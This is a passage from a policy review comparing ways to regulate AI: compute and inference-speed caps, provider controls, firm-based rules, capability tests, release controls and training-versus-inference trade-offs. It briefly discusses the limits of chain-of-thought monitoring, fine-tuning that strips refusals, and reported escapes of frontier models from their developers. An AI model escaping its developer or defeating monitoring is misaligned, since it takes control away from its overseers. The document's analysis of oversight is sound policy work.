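The reforms also depend on a provider that controls the machines. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can set any budget, so for these models Caparelli Piochi relies instead on disclosure in the model card, the description published with the weights. He acknowledges that his reforms don't deal with distillation, and that logs are useful only if the logged reasoning is what drove the output. The reforms also don't limit how much inference anyone may run, or require anyone to know where the chips are. They would improve the oversight of companies that already cooperate, which is a much smaller aim than his diagnosis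 suggests.

### Caps on speed

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wants to limit the speed at which AI systems run inference. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, since revised) argues that companies are racing to build systems that can replace human workers one for one, and that people will lose control of such systems. He would steer developers towards tools that lack at least one of high capability, autonomy and generality, mainly through strict legal liability for systems that have all three. Compute caps would be a backstop. The chapter *How to not build AGI* sets them at 10^27 FLOP for all the compute that goes into a model's output and 10^20 FLOP/s for the rate at which the system runs.

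The essay's *Appendixes* define total compute as every computation that could have changed the output, including the training run, data preparation and the training of any teacher model that supplied data. The count stops only where a human made a significant change to the input. Synthetic data and distillation, which a rule can easily miss, therefore count in full. The appendixes define the inference rate as the compute spent on the next output divided by the time between outputs. For one model running steadily, that is roughly the speed of the cluster it runs on.

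*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and describes 10^18 FLOP/s as Aguirre's licensing threshold. Aguirre's text uses that figure slightly differently. Developers would have to report any model that runs faster than that, and a cluster with fast links that can reach that speed would need regular permission from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips, to keep computing. Ordinary licences are a separate part of his plan, with tiers based on capability.

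*A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, sets stricter limits on computing speed than Aguirre does. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, its prohibition applies above 10^19 FLOP/s and its licence requirement above 10^17 FLOP/s, with the same 10^27 FLOP cap on training as Aguirre's. Aguirre describes the plan as more centralised than his own, since all frontier development would go through one international body. He endorses it too but thinks it needs more political will.

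The table converts the four speeds into numbers of H100s, using the chip's peak 16-bit speed. Prices are based on the 2025 cost of $500,000 for sixteen H100s, and power on Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 10 megawatts for 10,000 chips.

| Speed | Rule | H100-equivalents | Chips cost about | Power | Typical operators above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP/s | Aguirre: prohibited | 101,000 | $3.2bn | 100 MW | A few of the largest AI companies |
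| 10^19 FLOP/s | *A Narrow Path*: prohibited | 10,100 | $320m | 10 MW | Major AI companies and cloud providers |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | Aguirre: reporting and permission | 1,010 | $32m | 1 MW | Smaller cloud providers, well-funded start-ups |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | *A Narrow Path*: licensed | 101 | $3.2m | 0.1 MW | Universities and mid-sized firms with their own AI servers |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Most of these data centres don't hold AI chips, so there would be fewer licence holders under *A Narrow Path*, but there could still be thousands, compared with perhaps a few dozen organisations under either prohibition.

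The number of chips a cap allows depends on the number format, which Aguirre's caps don't specify. He estimates that 10^18 FLOP/s corresponds to about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. But a B200 is only two to three times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so he seems to have counted 16-bit operations for the H100 and 4-bit ones for the B200. If low-precision operations count the same as higher-precision ones, an operator reaches the cap with far fewer chips. A written rule would have to specify how to count them, as MIRI's draft does for training.

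A speed cap on a cluster also limits training, sometimes more tightly than a cap on total FLOP. Reaching 10^27 FLOP takes 116 days at 10^20 FLOP/s and more than three years at 10^19 FLOP/s. *A Narrow Path* would therefore make its own largest permitted training run impractical on a single cluster.

Aguirre's caps would still allow a great many agents. If a cluster runs DeepSeek-R1 at a tenth of its peak speed and each agent produces 50 tokens a second, the cluster could run about 1,500 agents at once just under his reporting line and about 150,000 just under his prohibition. These are low estimates, since R1 uses only a fraction of its weights for each token. Aguirre says that a compute limit, unless quite low, probably won't prevent AI powerful enough to cause serious social disruption. He intends the caps to stop a runaway to superintelligence. A government worried about a hundred thousand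 hacking agents would need much lower caps.

### A lower threshold for reasoning models, and a combined score

Other proposals keep a threshold on training compute but adjust it for inference. Ord suggests a high threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, for all models, and a lower one, such as 10^24, for models post-trained to use large amounts of inference compute. The lower threshold would cover DeepSeek-R1 but not DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on, although the two took nearly the same compute to train.

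Regulators could run this with the information they already collect. Ord's own reservation is that it adds complexity and blurs a clear boundary. It would also cover many more models. Dozens were already above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers now routinely train large models to reason at length, so in practice the lower threshold would become the main one. The rule still depends on training, so someone who builds an agent from a model's existing abilities doesn't trigger it. Anyone with V3's weights could also do the extra post-training without telling a regulator.

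A regime could score each model by multiplying its training compute by its inference compute, and regulate those above a set score. This is a natural measure if accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute, as in Ellis-Mohr and colleagues' theory, because adding the logarithms of two quantities is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the normal inference would get the same score as a model trained with 10^28 FLOP and run normally.

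That probably overweights inference. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that about 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute replace one of training compute, so inference should have a weight of about 0.7. The same model would then score like one trained with 7 × 10^26 FLOP, close to Ord's 10^27. The weight would need regular revision, and the exchange rate between training and inference differs between tasks.

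A combined score is more even-handed than two thresholds but has a worse practical problem. Unlike training compute, inference compute can change with each run, because whoever runs the model chooses how much to use. A company can report the maximum that its own service allows, but an open-weight model has no such maximum, so its score would depend on who was running it. The score also rises without limit as inference compute increases, although the gains in capability level off. A tiny model left running for a year could therefore score as dangerous without being capable.

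### What providers can already control

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a paper from April 2026, observed that the governance literature had no comprehensive framework for inference and warned that regulators might no longer be able to rely on the line between training and inference. Its companion, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), attempts such a framework by classifying twenty controls that operate while a model is running. Each control monitors use, verifies a provider's claims about its systems, or enforces a rule.

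Ansari rates each control on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", using evidence from four vendors. For fifteen of the twenty controls, a major provider already has the technology in commercial production. The rating shows only that the technology exists. Ansari assesses separately whether it is reliable enough for a regulator and whether it holds up against an opponent. A second rater checked seven of the controls and agreed on five. One of the two disagreements was over monitoring a model's chain of thought, which the second rater considered less ready. Caparelli Piochi's proposal to log reasoning relies on much the same kind of monitoring.

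How well the controls work depends on who might cheat. Ansari distinguishes between a model's developer, the company that deploys it, the end user, and whoever fine-tunes it or builds software around it. The controls work when the deploying company cooperates and the user has low or medium skill. For example, a cloud provider that wants to stop an ordinary customer from misusing a model has many ways to do so.

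Ansari found no control that is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, but a treaty needs controls that work on unwilling governments. Fine-tuning also removes safeguards built into a model, such as trained refusals, though controls on the platform around it can survive. The ratings cover large commercial providers, so they don't apply to people who run models on their own machines.

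Existing controls on training don't transfer directly to inference either. Under one proposal, cloud providers would check the identity of customers who rent large amounts of compute. That is manageable when a few firms book training runs that last months. Inference involves an enormous number of small requests, many written by software, and Ansari notes that nobody has worked out how identity checks would work for these.

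### Objections to covering inference

The most common objection is that inference is simply the use of AI, such as people translating letters, programmers fixing bugs and hospitals summarising notes. A ban on large training runs affects only a few companies and leaves these uses alone. Supporters of inference controls can answer that a speed cap set high enough would also affect few organisations. That is true of the cap itself, but not of the licences and permissions that would apply below it, which would put ordinary businesses under supervision.

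Privacy is a related complaint, and its seriousness depends on what inspectors check. Checking a speed cap requires counting operations, which Aguirre says the authorities could do with telemetry alone, without seeing data or models. He still expects objections over surveillance. Checking whether someone is using a model for harm requires looking at what they typed. Ansari points out that monitoring each query intrudes on users in a way that monitoring a training run does not. Caparelli Piochi's reasoning logs would also hold whatever the user gave the model, including medical or legal details. The controls that intrude least on privacy therefore reveal the least about misuse.

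If large clusters need regular permission to run, whoever grants it has great power over the economy, and a government could use that power against its opponents. Aguirre proposes that several governors hold keys and that a chip need signatures from a certain number of them to run. This would make abuse harder, provided the key holders are really independent of each other.

Whether Aguirre's speed cap would prohibit harmless services depends on which computation it counts. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents are about seventeen times his limit. If the cap applies to a cluster's total speed, a company that answers millions of unrelated questions on one very large cluster breaks it. His formal definition, however, counts only computation that could have affected a given output. One customer's question doesn't affect another's answer, so on that reading such a service is legal. But a hundred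 thousand agents working separately for one owner would be legal too, since none of them affects the others' output.

The permission rule is stricter because it depends on what a cluster can do. The firm in the earlier example, which uses 2,000 H100s only to answer customers' questions, has about 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That is far below both prohibition thresholds, but the firm would still need regular clearance from Aguirre's governor and a licence under *A Narrow Path*.

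Small operators are a harder problem for the whole approach. Sixteen H100s have only a sixth of the computing speed at which *A Narrow Path* would require a license, and about a sixtieth of the speed at which Aguirre would require permission. Neither plan's speed limits would apply to someone running agents on them.

Larger operators could also split their compute across sites. Training needs fast links between chips, but agents that cooperate by sending each other text can run in different buildings or countries. Under Aguirre's definition, their combined compute would count because their outputs depend on one another. The hardware check he proposes targets clusters with fast links, so it wouldn't find these agents.

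The authorities also couldn't be sure of finding the clusters above the line. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot AI facilities above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. An image classifier they cite found every facility above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Of the four speed limits, only the two prohibitions are at a scale where satellites are much use, and *A Narrow Path*'s prohibition is at the edge of that range. Enforcing the lower limits would involve the same difficulty finding small clusters that MIRI's treaty has.

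## The case for regulating models, firms or uses instead of compute

Limits on training don't cover models that people can already download, and the proposed caps on inference speed don't cover small operators. A third group of writers concludes that a count of operations is the wrong test. They would attach the rules to what a model can do, to the company that builds it, to the publication of its weights, or to the person who uses it. Some would focus mainly on protecting likely targets.

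All of these proposals are hard to apply to a group that downloads a strong open-weight model, gives it a browser and a command line, and runs copies on a few dozen rented and second-hand machines in different places. Nobody in the group trains anything, and no single site is big enough to attract attention.

### Hooker's critique of compute as a measure of risk

The computer scientist Sara Hooker makes the fullest case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and ability changes so fast that a threshold written into law will soon be outdated. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the best score among models with 13 billion weights or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion weights, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176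 billion. Hooker credits cleaner training data, better post-training, distillation and the use of tools, which add little or nothing to a model's training compute.

Her examples compare models by number of weights, though, and a small model trained on more text can use as much compute as a larger one. Most also compare newer models with older ones. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. Both claims can be true, since compute may rank models from the same year fairly well while a fixed legal threshold still goes out of date as methods improve.

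Hooker also doubts that anyone can choose a good threshold. To set one in advance, a government has to know at what scale a danger will appear. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how well a model will continue a piece of text, but particular skills improve much more erratically, and many of the formulas are based on fewer than a hundred models. No government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 rather than a nearby number. President Biden's 2023 order set a special threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The model xTrimoPGLM used about six times that many without presenting a clearly different risk from its predecessors. A developer could also have escaped the rule by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

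Finally, FLOP describe one model, whereas many products combine several models with search and other tools. The count is also the same whether or not a developer has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. (That matters less for open weights, since users can remove the refusals.)

Hooker would keep some role for compute. She would rank models each year on an index of several measures, including benchmarks for the specific dangers that worry a government, and examine the top 5 to 10%. Because the ranking is relative, the cutoff would rise automatically as models improve. But a model would drop off the list once enough better ones existed, even though it would still be able to do everything it could before. People running agents on scattered hardware will often use those older models.

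### Three problems with counting training compute

An essay by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind describes three ways in which training totals have become a worse guide to ability.

Some kinds of training improve a model's abilities far more per operation than others. The essay's main example is o1, which scored 95% on the hardest problems of a mathematics benchmark, up from GPT-4o's 50%. According to the essay, performance would barely have changed if OpenAI had spent the same extra compute on more pre-training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner example because the scores come from a single model at different points in its training. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as its base model's pre-training.

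Developers also spend compute on work that the usual total leaves out. The essay's three examples are distillation, synthetic data and the reward model, a separate model that scores attempts during reinforcement learning. Building a reward model can take millions of sample answers. OpenAI's researchers partly credited a strong "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but a normal training total wouldn't include the compute spent on it.

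The last problem is that tools can improve a model's performance after training without using any more training compute. Claude Code makes Anthropic's models much better at programming by connecting them to tools and databases, and OpenAI's o3 scores much higher with tools than without them.

The best argument against any compute figure is that training compute leaves out much of what makes an agent capable, and inference compute can't separate harmful work from useful work. Counting inference would capture some of what happens after training, but an agent that repairs a hospital's software and an agent that breaks into it might each use the 4 × 10^19 FLOP estimated earlier for a long task.

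The essay still supports using training compute to choose which models to examine, for much the same reasons as Heim and Koessler. Beyond that, it suggests better evaluations and rules on organisations or applications.

### Rules on the developing firm

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, want the law to apply to a company and its AI work as a whole. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1bn on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies to banks, whose products change quickly and where a failure in internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. For these reasons, American law regulates many financial firms by their size and other characteristics, whereas it regulates drugs one at a time because a pill doesn't usually become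 more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

With a firm-based trigger, nobody has to decide whether a failed training run counts towards the compute total, or when a modified model becomes a new one, because the company would report at regular intervals on whatever it was building. The rules could also cover risks that don't come from a model's training, such as poor protection of a valuable algorithm, sabotage by an employee, or hundreds of small models working together inside the company. A spending trigger counts the whole research budget, not just the final training runs that compute thresholds measure.

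Companies might divide their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts and regulators could handle this using banking law's existing tests of common control, especially since so few companies can claim to be at the frontier.

Unknown actors are the more serious weakness. The group with a few dozen machines would fall far below a $1bn trigger. The law could affect it only through the company that published the model, and that company may be foreign, like China's Z.ai. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that firm-based rules may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate those models. They mention strict limits on possessing and using strong models, but worry about the effect on personal liberty and doubt that such limits would work without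 close international cooperation.

They presented this in 2025 as a possible future. In August 2026, CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* reported that researchers were increasingly worried about cheaper, more efficient models, while escapes by frontier models dominated the news.

Compute would still matter under a firm-based law, because it is one of the largest AI expenses and a legislature could use compute spending alone to decide which firms the law covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a hybrid in which training one model above 10^26 FLOP brings all of a company's AI work under the rules.

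### Tests of what a model can do

A regulator could instead test models for dangerous abilities and apply the rules to those that exceed a set level, however much compute went into them. The test would need a large inference budget. Evaluators would give the model tools, time for long reasoning and many attempts, and would record its best results, since anyone who downloads the model can do the same. They should also repeat the test at several budgets. If the score levels off, the result at the largest budget probably reflects most of what the model can do with those tools. If the score is still rising, the result is only a minimum estimate of the model's ability.

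Tests have one advantage against the scattered group. An authority can download an open-weight model and test it without asking the developer, then test it again when better agent software appears. But after a bad result, the authority can't recall the copies and can only warn the people who might be attacked.

The United States has moved furthest towards a capability test. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark of cyber ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The order contains no compute figure. Developers may give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a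 licensing requirement.

It is hard to judge how well this works. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, officials finalised the testing framework by the beginning of August but still had not published it in September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process productive. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* relates that people familiar with the plan told Politico it would cover only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper software. If so, it would leave out many of the models that people run on their own machines.

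The basic objection to capability rules, raised by Scher and colleagues, is that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Hooker's evidence on scaling laws supports this. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. They also think a law triggered by dangerous findings would give companies a reason not to look for them. Under a capability rule, the regulator would therefore use training compute to decide which runs to watch before there was anything to test.

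### Control over the release of weights

Nobody can recall published weights, so a rule can keep a model from the scattered group only if it applies before publication. A release rule would require tests before publication and let an authority delay or forbid it.

Governments have begun to interfere with model releases, though the known cases involve models that companies serve themselves. Anthropic halted access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group ARI, claims that the administration regularly prevents frontier releases on criteria it hasn't specified.

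Two proposals in Congress would put such powers into law. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a narrower draft that Anthropic has circulated. Under this draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that a model posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1bn in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer. This is a high standard, written by a company it would regulate. Much of the danger of an open-weight model lies in what others may build with it months later, which would be difficult to prove as a near-term risk.

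Release rules do nothing about weights that are already public, and they leave gaps for future models. A foreign developer can publish a model that an American one may not, and a competitor can copy some of a closed model's ability by collecting its answers, as Anthropic says MiniMax did. Thieves may also take unreleased weights, which is one reason Illinois's new law requires large developers' safety frameworks to cover the security of those weights. Compute could help identify which models to hold back for testing.

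### Duties on people who deploy agents

Rules on use apply wherever the hardware is, so they seem well suited to scattered agents. A legislature could require anyone who deploys an agent to register it, keep logs, limit its permissions and pay for the damage it does. A hospital or a bank would probably comply. But most of these measures need the deployer's cooperation, so Ansari's finding about inference controls also applies here.

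Criminals won't register, so against them use-based rules amount to ordinary criminal law. Trump's June order tells the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. But prosecution requires an identified suspect and usually follows the harm. It is therefore a poor defence against an attack that could kill many people, though it may deter some people from trying smaller ones.

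Broad duties on users can also burden people who pose no danger. HB 1709, a Texas bill, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affected decisions about jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan read it as possibly requiring a small firm that advertised a job on social media to assess the platform's algorithm. They add that a user can't detect or correct a tendency to deceive that the model acquired in training.

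Most use-based rules now in force or on their way have aims other than limiting AI. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) lists Colorado's statute on automated decisions and similar rules in Illinois and California, which cover issues such as discrimination and misuse of data. None of them limits what an agent may do at scale.

Compute would play a supporting role under rules on use. A cloud provider's records can show who rented the machines behind an attack, and chip sales records may help identify an owner. Neither kind of record would help much with a graphics card bought second-hand for cash.

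### Hardening likely targets

Governments can make attacks less likely to succeed even if nobody can recall the weights or find every machine. Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend "massive societal investment" in protecting critical infrastructure if dangerous abilities spread. Unlike the other alternatives, this would work against the scattered group even if nobody identified it.

The June order began some of this work by giving officials 30 days to issue directives on defending federal systems and to set up a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws, check them and distribute patches. Officials were also to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. In October, the NSA (2026) and other agencies published advice on how organisations can prepare for and manage incidents involving "super intelligence", the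 administration's term for advanced AI.

Whether defenders can keep up depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. By Epoch AI's October estimate, defenders who get the best closed models immediately have about half a year to fix the flaws those models find before anyone can run an equally capable model on private hardware. A cloud company may manage that, but a water utility with old control equipment probably won't, and attackers need only one unfixed flaw. Early access also helps more with software than with biology, because a patch can reach millions of computers in a day, while vaccines and air filters take much longer to distribute.

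Under this approach, defenders need a lot of inference compute to search large amounts of code for flaws, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect defence to depend on deploying frontier models widely. A tight cap on inference would therefore slow defenders as well as attackers, and it would constrain a large company more than a group small enough to escape the cap.

### How legislators have combined the tests

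Most recent laws and bills add these tests to a compute threshold instead of replacing it. The table shows what brings a developer or model under each rule.

| Rule | Training compute | Size of the firm | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP | No test | Developer can rebut the presumption by showing weaker abilities than the most advanced models |
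| California and Illinois laws | Above 10^26 | Heaviest duties above $500m annual revenue | No test |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced July 2026 | Above 10^26, adjustable by rule | Duties rise with size | No test |
| Anthropic's proposed federal rules | "Very large" models | Over $500m a year from AI, or over $1bn a year on AI research | No test |
| Trump's order of June 2026 | No test | No test | Classified cyber benchmark, voluntary |

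The Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, goes furthest in regulating firms. From 2028 the largest developers must pay for annual independent audits, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a similar duty in the House bill, which would require the very largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Lawfare reports that officials are also considering a self-regulatory body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer.

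New York, by contrast, amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to remove coverage of distilled models and bring the wording into line with California's. The amended law therefore covers fewer of the small, capable models that people can run on modest hardware.

Only the June order doesn't use compute at all, and its secrecy shows one practical use of a compute threshold. A developer can calculate its own FLOP but can't know whether its model will fail a classified test. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests a public screen based on compute or capability, followed by detailed tests that stay secret. Export controls already work much like this, with published limits on hardware performance. Heim and Koessler likewise think it is misguided to argue over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds, because one supplements the other.

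A compute filter becomes less selective over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to replace the fixed compute threshold with a definition based on capability. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would update that definition as the technology advanced, so that the strictest rules would still cover only a few models. That would spare many harmless developers. But if officials keep the list short by following the frontier, they will drop older models just as those models become cheap enough to run almost anywhere.

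## How far inference can substitute for training

A cap on training is somewhat less effective if people can make up for a smaller training run by using more compute each time they run the model. How much less depends on the exchange rate (how many times more inference it takes to save a factor of ten in training) and the span (how far that trade can go before extra inference stops helping). Ord's example of a 10^24 FLOP model that performs like a 10^27 FLOP one requires the trade to hold across three orders of magnitude of training. Several researchers have estimated the exchange rate and roughly agree, but there is much less evidence for a span that long.

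### Four ways to spend more inference on a task

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let the model reason for longer, as OpenAI's o1 does. The extra reasoning lets it try a second approach or go back and fix a mistake. An agent does the same over a longer session, and can also use the results of its tool calls. When the text becomes too long for the model to take in at once, the software replaces the older part with a summary and the session continues.

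Repeated sampling means running the model several times on the same problem and keeping the best answer. The attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500. But the right answer then has to be found among the wrong ones. A computer can do this with little computation when the answer is a program with automatic tests or a formal proof. For a medical question, it takes a second model, a majority vote or a doctor.

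In search, a program has the model propose several next steps, scores each partial solution, and continues from the most promising ones. AlphaGo Zero played this way, and a technique called Tree of Thoughts does the same with a language model's reasoning steps.

A team of agents combines these methods. One copy of the model divides a job into parts, other copies work on the parts at the same time, and another checks or merges the results. Teams finish sooner than a single agent, but none of the estimates below measures how much more they can do, so teams are the least understood of the four methods.

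### Why the gains flatten

Repeated sampling cannot solve problems that are beyond the model. Suppose that on each attempt a model has a 20% chance of solving any problem in one half of a benchmark and no chance of solving any in the other half. Its average success rate is 10%, and applying that average to every problem would predict that twenty attempts solve 88% of them. The actual figure is 49%, and it cannot exceed 50% however many attempts the model makes. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) avoids this mistake by modelling the whole spread of difficulty instead of the average.

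Sampling also helps less when the checker that chooses among answers is unreliable. More samples then give it more wrong answers to choose from, and the score levels off well below what the model could reach with a perfect checker.

Longer reasoning fails differently, because the model stops producing new answers. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models millions of tokens per problem and up to 999 chances to submit an answer. McFadyen and most of the team work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Their software stopped a run once the model had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. On three of their benchmarks, 92–100% of the unsuccessful runs ended that way, with most of the budget unspent. Models also sometimes reach a right answer and then abandon it, which happened most often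 on medical questions.

Even where gains continue, they get expensive, since accuracy tends to rise only with the logarithm of compute.

A flat curve doesn't always show a real limit, though. A benchmark may cap the number of turns or the running time, and a model's score may stop rising only because of that cap. Scores also can't pass 100%, so a strong model's curve flattens near the top whatever it could do on harder problems.

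### The 2023 estimate of the exchange rate

Ord's figures come largely from *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), a study for Epoch AI that predates reasoning models by more than a year. Villalobos and Atkinson used published results to work out, for each of several techniques, which combinations of training and inference gave the same performance. The techniques included search in the board game Hex, smaller models with more training data, and repeated sampling on programming and mathematics problems. Their conclusions depend heavily on the kind of task.

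| Kind of task | Extra inference | Training saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need rare facts or narrow skills | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning, or tasks that split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks where checking is cheap and failed attempts cost little | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

Results for AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming model, show that inference can replace much more training when the model can check all its attempts. When AlphaCode could submit only ten of its attempts, using 28 times more inference saved a factor of ten in training, and further inference saved no more. When it could test every attempt, about six orders of magnitude more inference seemed to replace three or four orders of magnitude of training.

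Villalobos and Atkinson say they have low confidence in the second result, which they extrapolated over twice the range of their data. On easier mathematics problems, the gains from unlimited attempts did stop. In Hex, combining two techniques saved nearly as much as the sum of their separate savings. Villalobos and Atkinson doubt this holds in general, and expect no combination of techniques to save more than three to four orders of magnitude of training compute.

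They had seen the large span only in programming and formal proofs, but they name hacking and chip design as other tasks where it might appear. Hacking fits well because an attack can be tried on a test copy of a system to see whether it gets in. Extra inference can therefore help someone who wants a working exploit more than someone who wants good medical advice.

Later work mostly supports the modest end of these estimates. *FLOP-Efficient Training* (2026), by researchers at Huawei and the University of Waterloo, describes stopping training early and making up the difference with inference. In the best case this saved 92% of training compute, a factor of about 12. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that extra sampling is worth more than extra training when the checker is good and the task fairly easy, and that this advantage shrinks as tasks get harder.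 Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* estimates that the trade often spans a few orders of magnitude, beyond which returns diminish.

All these estimates describe developers who were free to train as much as they could afford. A developer under a cap would design the model differently, and Roberts and colleagues suggest how. The usual rule, named Chinchilla after the DeepMind model that established it, is to train on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They asked what changes if the developer also has a fixed compute budget for inference. Compute per token is proportional to a model's size, so a budget that covers one attempt by a 70-billion-weight model covers 70 attempts by a 1-billion-weight model. They fitted formulas to 106 small models and found that the best choice was a much smaller model, trained on far more text per weight and sampled many times. Models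 they then trained this way beat the Chinchilla-style ones at the same total compute.

The largest of these models had only 901 million weights, and the tasks were simple and assumed a perfect checker, so this is weak evidence about frontier systems. But it means that exchange rates from existing models probably understate what a developer could do by planning for a cap from the start.

### Ruiloba Portilla's analysis of newer models

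Ruiloba Portilla tested the trade-off between training and inference compute on models released up to 2026, using public data. The scores and token counts come from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, and the training compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates. The main analysis covers four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a mathematics competition called AIME, a collection of very hard expert questions called Humanity's Last Exam, and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each benchmark, Ruiloba Portilla sorted the runs into eight bands by the number of tokens the model produced and averaged the ten best scores in each band, then repeated this separately for models in different ranges of training compute and for models from different half-years.

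In every half-year with enough data, average scores rose with the number of tokens used and then levelled off or fell. Newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens. On all but the long-document test, their scores also tended to peak at a higher number of tokens, so they could use more inference before the gains stopped. In most periods, the run that used the most tokens did not get the best score.

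This is good evidence that adding tokens doesn't help indefinitely, but weaker evidence about where any one model stops improving. The runs in the highest token band come from different models than the runs in the lowest, so a flat curve might mean only that some of the models that use the most tokens aren't very good. Finding a plateau directly requires giving the same model more and more tokens.

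Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. This is the most important result for a training cap because, if it holds, a small model cannot match a large one when both use the same amount of inference, however large that amount is. Part of the advantage may come from better methods, since the models with the most training compute also tend to be recent.

OpenAI's two open models allow a cleaner comparison because they were released on the same day. By Epoch AI's estimates, gpt-oss-20b took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120b about 4.9 × 10^24, nine times as much. MIRI's proposed ban at 10^24 FLOP falls between the two. On the benchmarks compared, the larger model scored higher at every token budget, so in this case the model the treaty would allow did not catch up with the one it would forbid.

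Each model's gain from extra tokens varied a lot between benchmarks. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one for the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that the larger model makes better use of tokens on hard benchmarks, while the smaller one benefits on problems already within its reach. Benchmark difficulty only roughly matches this pattern, and each gain was estimated from two points, the low and high effort settings.

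The data suggest that inference is a poorer substitute for training on hard tasks, as *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* would also predict. If larger models gain more per token on harder and longer tasks, as the essay says, extra tokens widen the gap between large and small models, making it harder for a small model to catch up. The essay wrongly concludes from this that inference replaces training most effectively on such tasks.

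Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges several limitations. There are too few public runs to tell whether diminishing returns are getting weaker for models of a given training compute, or whether the exchange rate between training and inference compute is changing. The benchmarks lean towards science and problems with checkable answers. The training compute figures for most closed models are outside estimates, and token counts don't reflect that larger models use more compute per token. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling.

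### Ord's example at several exchange rates

Ruiloba Portilla's rate of 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for each one of training is based on a single score on a single benchmark. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the group of models trained with around 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and the group trained with around 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300.

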